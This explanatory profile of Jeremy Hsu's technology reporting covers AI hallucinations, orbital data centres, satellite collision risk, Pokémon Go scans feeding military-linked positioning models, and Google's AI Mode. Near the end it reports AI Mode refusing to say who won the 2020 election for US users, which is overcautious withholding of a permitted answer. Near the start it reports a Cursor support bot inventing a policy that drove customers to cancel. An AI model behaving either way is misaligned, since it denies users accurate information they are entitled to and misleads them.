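In May 2025 New Scientist ran a story arguing that AI hallucinations were getting worse and here to stay. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents as fact. The Star's *AI is getting more powerful, but its hallucinations are getting worse* (2025), a reprint from the New York Times, gives the example of a support bot for the programming tool Cursor that told customers they could no longer use the tool on more than one computer. Some cancelled their accounts before learning that the company had no such policy.

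The New York Times was writing about reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. One of these, OpenAI's o3, hallucinated 33 percent of the time on a test about public figures, according to Newser's *A Big Problem for AI* (2025), which summarizes the Times article. That figure applies to one kind of factual question, not to very different tasks such as shortening an email.

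Comparing two models on such a test is also hard because a model can avoid mistakes by declining to answer. Suppose one model answers 50 questions out of 100 and gets 10 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 25 wrong. The second makes more than twice as many mistakes, but it also gives 75 correct answers, compared with 40 from the first. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For a customer with a question about a bill, "I don't know" is often better than a guess.

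The prediction that hallucinations would persist is very likely to be right if it means only that chatbots will always make some things up, since a single invented fact is enough to confirm it. It could be wrong if it means that the rate won't fall much, but the result for o3 isn't enough to tell. OpenAI has released several newer models since then, including the GPT-5.2 that Payne used in the wargames, so 33 percent shouldn't be quoted as a current rate. A fair test would put the same questions to old and new models and count refusals separately from mistakes.

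## Scientific American and Ars Technica, 2025 and 2026

By June 2026 Hsu had left New Scientist and was writing for the technology news site Ars Technica. No published source seems to give a date or reason for either move. His Bluesky profile listed no employer in November 2025 and Ars Technica in 2026. The Org's page *Jeremy Hsu* is out of date and still lists him at New Scientist.

In late 2025 he also wrote two stories for Scientific American. The previous story in the magazine's list of his work is about nuclear power ten years after the 2011 Fukushima accident. The gap roughly matches his time at New Scientist, and staff reporters don't often write for a competing magazine, so he may well have been freelancing again by late 2025. Scientific American's note about him doesn't mention New Scientist, but it could be out of date.

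### Data centres and traffic in orbit

In Scientific American's *Data Centers in Space Aren’t as Wild as They Sound*, Hsu described companies' plans to orbit data centres, the facilities that house the computers used to train and run AI. He reported that data centres would account for nearly half the growth in US electricity demand up to 2030, and that local officials had begun to balk at approving new ones. Google had announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for satellites carrying its AI chips, with a test mission in 2027. A start-up called Starcloud had launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip. It hoped to have a five-gigawatt data centre in orbit by 2035, which would use about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce.

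The attraction of orbit is sunlight. Most of the proposals use an orbit that follows the line between day and night, where solar panels would be in the sun almost all the time, with no clouds or air in the way. Sunlight in orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, so if the panels turned 22 percent of that into electricity, Starcloud would need about 17 square kilometres of them.

Nearly all of the electricity would end up as heat. On Earth, air or water carries it away from the chips. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) points out that this doesn't work where there is no air, so a satellite has to radiate its heat away as infrared light. A perfect radiator gives off σT⁴ of power per square metre, where T is its temperature above absolute zero and σ is a constant. At 20°C that is about 420 watts from each face, so five gigawatts would take about six square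 kilometres of two-sided panel, ignoring any heat the panel absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. At 60°C it would take less than four, but the chips would have to run hotter too. Starcloud told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that it needs "very large low-cost, low-mass, deployable radiators".

Benjamin Lee, a computer engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hsu that data centres in space would need a very large number of launches to compete with those on Earth, even with launch prices falling. The chips also need protection from radiation, and operators would have to replace them every five or six years. Google's team estimated that its plan would make sense only if launches cost less than $200 a kilogram by 2035.

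Cheap energy is the main argument for orbital data centres, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), but it may not be a very strong one. An H100 chip costs around $30,000. With its share of the cooling and other equipment, it might draw 1.4 kilowatts, and that electricity would cost a little over $4,000 over five years at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Free electricity would therefore save much less than the chip costs. Launching Starcloud's first satellite would cost $12,000 even at Google's target price, although a big data centre would presumably need much less weight per chip.

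The argument is stronger if companies can't get the electricity on Earth at any price. Philip Johnston, Starcloud's chief executive, made this case in an NPR story carried by the public radio station WYSU (2026). He predicted in April that within six months companies would be "leaving chips in warehouses" because they couldn't power them. Starcloud would benefit from such a shortage because it sells computing in orbit. It had by then run one of Google's AI models in orbit, and planned to launch a satellite in October with 100 times the power of its first.

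Hsu spent much of his article on the environmental impact. Starcloud estimated that a solar-powered data centre in space would cause a tenth of the carbon emissions of one on the ground that ran on natural gas. Researchers at Saarland University in Germany calculated that it could cause ten times the emissions of a data centre on Earth, counting rocket launches and the hardware that burns up on re-entry. The estimates are less contradictory than they look, because a data centre that runs on gas has high emissions. Hsu doesn't say what powered the one in the Saarland comparison, or whether Starcloud counted re-entry. Re-entry makes a large difference, since Andreas Schmidt, one of the Saarland researchers, told him that most of the extra emissions come from burning rocket stages and hardware. The burning also produces pollutants that damage the ozone layer.

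Johnston answered astronomers by saying that people would see the data centres only at dawn and dusk. But Samantha Lawler, an astronomer at the University of Regina in Canada, pointed out that some observers search for near-Earth asteroids at twilight. Hsu's own assessment near the end is less enthusiastic than the headline. He calls orbital data centres mostly an idea, with a few small prototypes and "a stack of ambitious slide decks".

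Lawler was also worried about space junk, a subject close to that of Hsu's other story, *Satellites Used to Have Months to Avoid Collisions*, in Scientific American. The story covers the CRASH Clock, a measure which Aaron Boley of the University of British Columbia and his colleagues devised. It estimates how long it would be before two objects collided or passed dangerously close to each other if a solar storm or a software fault stopped operators from steering their satellites. The estimate fell from 164 days in January 2018 to about 5.5 days by June 2025.

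Most of the change is due to very large groups of satellites, especially SpaceX's Starlink, which had more than 9,000 in operation, about two thirds of all active satellites. The risk grows faster than the number of satellites because it depends on how many pairs could collide, and doubling the satellites in the same band of orbits makes about four times as many pairs. If nothing else changed, a fivefold or sixfold increase in satellites would be enough to explain the thirtyfold drop.

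Hsu also writes that the average satellite faces a 17 percent chance of a dangerous approach within 24 hours. The figure almost certainly applies to low orbit as a whole. If such approaches happen at random, once every 5.5 days on average, the chance of at least one in a day is 1 − e^(−1/5.5), or 17 percent. If each satellite faced that risk, there would be many hundreds of dangerous approaches a day, and the thousands of dead satellites that nobody can steer would be hitting things all the time.

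Hsu makes clear that the clock relies on simplified assumptions about how satellites are spread out and ignores differences in how cautious their operators are. He also notes that the latest figures were unpublished. Aaron Rosengren, an engineer at the University of California, San Diego, who had no part in the study, told him that "the exact number matters less than the trend". In a close call in 2019, a European science satellite had to dodge a Starlink satellite, partly because a bug had interfered with communication between the operators.

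### Pokémon Go and military drones

At Ars Technica, Hsu returned to military technology. In June 2026 he reported that images submitted by Pokémon Go players had helped train a positioning system that was set to be used for drone navigation.

In Pokémon Go, players walk around real places to catch cartoon creatures on their phones. Starting in 2021, they could also film short videos of the places they visited, according to virtual.reality.news. Midlane (2026) reports in *Pokémon Go Scans May Have Been Used to Train US Military Drones* that they earned points for doing so. The game's maker, Niantic, was fairly open about what it did with players' data. According to 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Players Have Unwittingly Trained AI to Navigate the World*, the company announced that it was building a "Large Geospatial Model" that could help robots navigate.

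A camera-based positioning system starts with many pictures of the same place, such as a fountain, from different angles. Software finds details that appear in several pictures and maps their positions in three dimensions. When a phone or robot later takes a new picture, the software matches its details to the map and uses them to calculate where the camera is and which way it is facing. The system doesn't need GPS, which armed forces often jam in war zones.

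Niantic Spatial, a separate company formed from Niantic's mapping business, announced a partnership in December 2025 with Vantor, a military contractor that makes 3D maps from satellite images. Slashdot's *Pokemon Go Data Was Used To Help Train AI Systems Being Developed* cites a report that the partners were combining Niantic Spatial's system with Vantor's drone navigation software for military and intelligence use. Together, the companies would have both ground-level and overhead views.

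Both companies told Guardian Australia that Vantor never received the players' scans, but they confirmed that the scans had trained Niantic's underlying models. The Guardian Australia report appears in the University of Sydney's *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones in war*. The difference between sharing scans and training models on them is important because, although a map of a fountain in Sydney is no use to a drone somewhere else, a model trained on enough fountains and street corners may get better at matching pictures of places where nobody played the game.

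Saying that players trained military drones would therefore overstate the evidence. In PC Gamer's *Pokémon Go data was used to help train AI systems being developed*, Vantor said that its positioning without GPS is based on its own satellite data. But it wouldn't say whether players' scans had helped to train its upcoming models, according to The A.V. Club (2026). virtual.reality.news warned that the early stories all came from a single investigation by the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The companies have since confirmed the training itself, so the main uncertainty is how much the scans contributed to whatever Vantor ends up using. Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, thought that would be very hard to say exactly, but that the system would never have progressed so quickly without them.

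Trouw's figure of nearly 30 billion scans is also doubtful. The game had about 110 million monthly players at the end of 2025, so each would have had to record an average of some 270 videos with an opt-in feature. The figure may be for the separate images in the videos.

Niantic Spatial defended itself by saying that players had chosen to submit scans and had accepted the terms of service. It also told The A.V. Club that it no longer gets data from the game, which now belongs to Scopely. Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, found the military use of civilian data troubling and pointed out that most people don't read such terms. A player who did read them in 2021 couldn't have known about a partnership that came four years later. Google's employees were able to protest against Project Maven while the company was still working on it, but a Pokémon Go player who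 objects now can stop scanning without being able to easily remove an old video from a trained model.

### Google's AI Mode and the 2020 election

Ars Technica's team ran its own test of AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, in October 2026, a few days before the US midterm elections. People had noticed that the chatbot gave no answer when asked who won the 2020 presidential election. The test was the newsroom's work, so it doesn't belong on a list of Hsu's stories.

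AI Mode named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 elections, but when asked about 2020, it referred people to the Federal Election Commission's official results, according to Bickerton (2026) in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election*. None of these answers was false, but leaving out only the 2020 winner makes that result look doubtful, and Trump has long claimed that the 2020 election was rigged.

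Katz (2026), in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, put the question to Google's separate Gemini chatbot, which named Joe Biden. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, reports that Ars Technica's team got a straight answer from AI Mode each time they asked as if from Taiwan, Russia, France and Canada, using VPNs, services that make a user appear to be in another country. A Fast Company journalist in Britain also got Biden's name, until she set her VPN to the United States.

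These tests suggest that Google had restricted AI Mode's answers to Americans about elections, and make it very unlikely that AI Mode simply lacked the information. Molloy notes that it also gave no answer when asked whether Senator Lisa Murkowski was up for re-election. That would fit a clumsy precaution before the midterms, but it wouldn't explain why AI Mode answered questions about 2016 and 2024. Google blamed a "technology gap" and seems to have fixed the problem within a day or so, but as Molloy points out, nobody outside the company can check its explanation.

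### Opinions on social media

Hsu has posted only a few opinions about technology on social media. One is about the lack of a comprehensive data privacy law in the United States, which has separate federal rules for data such as medical records and young children's information, and a patchwork of state laws. He presumably thinks the country should have a comprehensive law, but he didn't propose one. A law like the European Union's, which limits how companies can reuse personal data collected for another purpose, might not have covered much of the Pokémon Go case, because it protects information about people and a video of a fountain may not contain any.

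He has also remarked on how cheaply an AI-generated song reached the top of one sales chart. Sales charts count purchases, and most people now stream music instead of buying it, so a song can reach number one with surprisingly few sales. If 3,000 downloads at a dollar each were enough, for example, anyone with $3,000 could buy the top spot. Hsu's point is more about the chart than the music, and is similar to his 2010 question about what China's impressive patent count really measured.
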